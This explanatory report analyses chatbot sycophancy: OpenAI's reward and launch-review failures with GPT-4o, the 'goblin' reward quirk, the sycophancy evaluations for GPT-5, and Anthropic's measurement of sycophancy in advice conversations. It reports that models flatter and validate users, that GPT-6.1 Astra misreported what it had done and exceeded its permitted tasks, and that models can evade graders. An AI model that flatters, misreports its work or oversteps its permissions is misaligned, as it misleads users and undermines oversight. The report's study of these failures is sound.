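OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people who click these buttons are rating replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. A click also records how a reply seemed at the time rather than how the advice turned out. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

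The update also included other changes, such as to the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still do harm together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the combined reward puts a candid reply 0.16 points ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each take 0.08 off that lead. The candid reply still leads after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.08 after all three. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that flatters 30% of the time, the trained model would flatter 8% of the time with none of the changes, 16% with one and 49% with all three.

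OpenAI is more certain about what it did than about why the model changed:

| Statement | How OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | As fact |
| Tests before launch generally looked good, and none tracked sycophancy | As fact |
| Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | As fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
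| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The company published this a week after the release and called it an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is firmer. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have been the direct test of their effect. The accounts therefore establish that user approval was part of the reward, but not how much of the flattery it caused.

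### Why the launch review missed it

OpenAI reviewed updates with automated tests of such things as mathematics, coding and personality. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users, and tests for hallucination and deception, which it used mainly to track progress. In-house experts talked to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

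None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

They also describe how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language.

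Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the people who decided to launch the model knew about the channel, though, they overruled a specific objection and not just a vague feeling.

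OpenAI considered holding the update back but released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling the experts on the basis of automated tests and A/B results.

The A/B test was a weak check because it measured user approval, and OpenAI had already trained the model partly on user approval through the new reward. The in-house experts were closer to what Coyne calls extension, since their job was to apply the Model Spec. They were the only people in the review whose standard for a good reply differed from the users', but OpenAI gave their objection less weight than the users' approval.

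The experts' doubts are hard to judge in hindsight because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that then caused no trouble. If they felt that something was off before most launches, the feeling was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI could have settled the matter with a test, such as showing the model bad business plans and counting how often it praised them.

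The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Goblins

A sillier case provides better evidence of how a reward can affect a released model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began around GPT-5.1, when ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities ChatGPT offered at the time, produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did.

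The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing those words higher. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common in answers without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers to train later models, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

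In this case, a habit rewarded on one kind of prompt spread to others, which theory could not have predicted. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model produced the Nerdy scores, so the case is evidence about faulty rewards in general rather than about human raters. Users and employees noticed the goblins before any evaluation detected them, as had happened with the flattery.

### Promises after the rollback

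In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

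OpenAI kept at least its promise about testing when it launched GPT-5, its next flagship model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy evaluation in which lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

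OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce flattery, but it makes the evaluation harder to interpret. The system card does not explain who or what assigned the score, or whether the same grader also produced the published results. If the same grader did both, the model may have learned to avoid whatever that grader recognises as flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the reduction but warns that penalising obvious flattery could eventually teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice.

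Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer. In its announcement, which a user quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said internal tests had shown "no rise in sycophancy" but gave no figures. It had therefore checked a small update for sycophancy and told users about the change, as it had promised. Contractors on Project Lily now also mark replies down for flattery.

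OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, adds tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Language models grade the chatbot's replies, mainly on whether the replies break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from August 2026, introduced separate mental-health evaluations for users under 18. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in an earlier model's mental-health results and objected that the tests measure only whether the model violated policy. A reply could comply with the policy and still encourage someone to depend on the chatbot.

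The commercial reasons to please users remain. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal could influence which version the company chooses to release, though it does not mean that daily use became a training reward.

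### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Incidents attract attention because they are unusual, so measuring how common sycophancy is in ordinary use requires sampling conversations whether or not anyone complained. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does this for the company's own chatbot. The researchers took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

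A classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written instructions, was used to judge whether Claude had been sycophantic. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

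These rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%. If it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 2%, the true rate would be about 12%. People checked a small subset of the classifier's labels, from conversations that users had agreed to share. Its errors may also vary by topic. It could mistake a respectful answer about someone's faith for excessive agreement, which would inflate the figure for spirituality.

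Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic suggests that pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, because Claude has been trained to be empathetic and is given only one side of the story. Some of the gap may come from the definition of sycophancy, which includes failing to hold a position, since this can only happen when someone challenges the model.

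Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations with the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. During training, Claude gave two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution. The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic tested this by having the new model continue real conversations, picked because earlier versions had been sycophantic in them, so the result may overstate the improvement in ordinary use. Anthropic also acknowledges that much else changed between the two versions, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

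The test conversations came from users who had clicked Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. OpenAI's April update had used such clicks as a reward. Anthropic used them to choose conversations and judged the replies by its own standard, so a user's thumbs-up for a flattering answer would not count in the answer's favour. That standard also reflects human judgment, that of the people who wrote the constitution and the classifier's instructions.

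### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model's planned October release because of how the model behaved. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

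The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain described a tension between keeping a model within its permitted scope and having it push through obstacles. A reward for finishing tasks could conceivably teach a model to keep going without permission, but OpenAI has not established the cause and plans to investigate.

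Little is known about the part people played in these tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions that the model was not honest with "testers", but none of these reports explains whether people or AI judges graded its conduct, how many cases they examined, or how often they agreed. For the previous model, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI adds that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. Software presumably did most of the flagging at that scale, but people still had to define misbehaviour, decide how much of it was acceptable and make the final decision.

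OpenAI released an update in April 2025 despite its experts' doubts, but this time it held back the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, because Astra had measured worse than its predecessor. OpenAI was also under far more outside pressure than before. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and that Florida's attorney general had sued the company and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further with rewards for the correct behaviour.

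### Reported harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The New York Times reports that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about a suicide method. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A lawsuit does not establish that the chatbot caused a death, which is for the courts to decide.

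The April update alone can't account for these cases, because HH was public for only a few days and the newspaper describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. Other versions of GPT-4o were also sycophantic, but their flattery may not have come from user ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before RLHF. Memory, long conversations, weak safeguards, and the person's health and circumstances could also have contributed.

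The cases also don't show how much chatbots increase the rate of crises. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* notes that nearly all of a handful of reported cases involved ChatGPT, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, some of whom would have been ill anyway. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

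Research on users has a similar difficulty. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more.

An A/B test could provide better evidence, because it normally assigns people to versions at random. OpenAI's tests recorded clicks, preferences and usage. If they had also measured users' wellbeing, with their consent, they might have shown whether one version was worse for people. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, the two versions would have to differ only in whether training used those ratings as a reward, but HH differed from its predecessor in several other ways.

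### How often such failures happen

The GPT-4o case shows that a developer following its ordinary process can reward a model for pleasing users and then release it over expert objections. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of the five failed, and each had the same chance of failing independently of the others, a 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If GG was another of the five and also counts as a failure, the interval is about 5% to 85%.

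Outsiders also hear mostly about failures that users can see. HH was so effusive that people complained within hours, but a model that agreed a little too readily with worried or angry users might never cause an outcry. Anthropic's study can detect this milder behaviour because it does not depend on complaints, but it cannot trace a sycophantic reply back to the judgments that trained the model.
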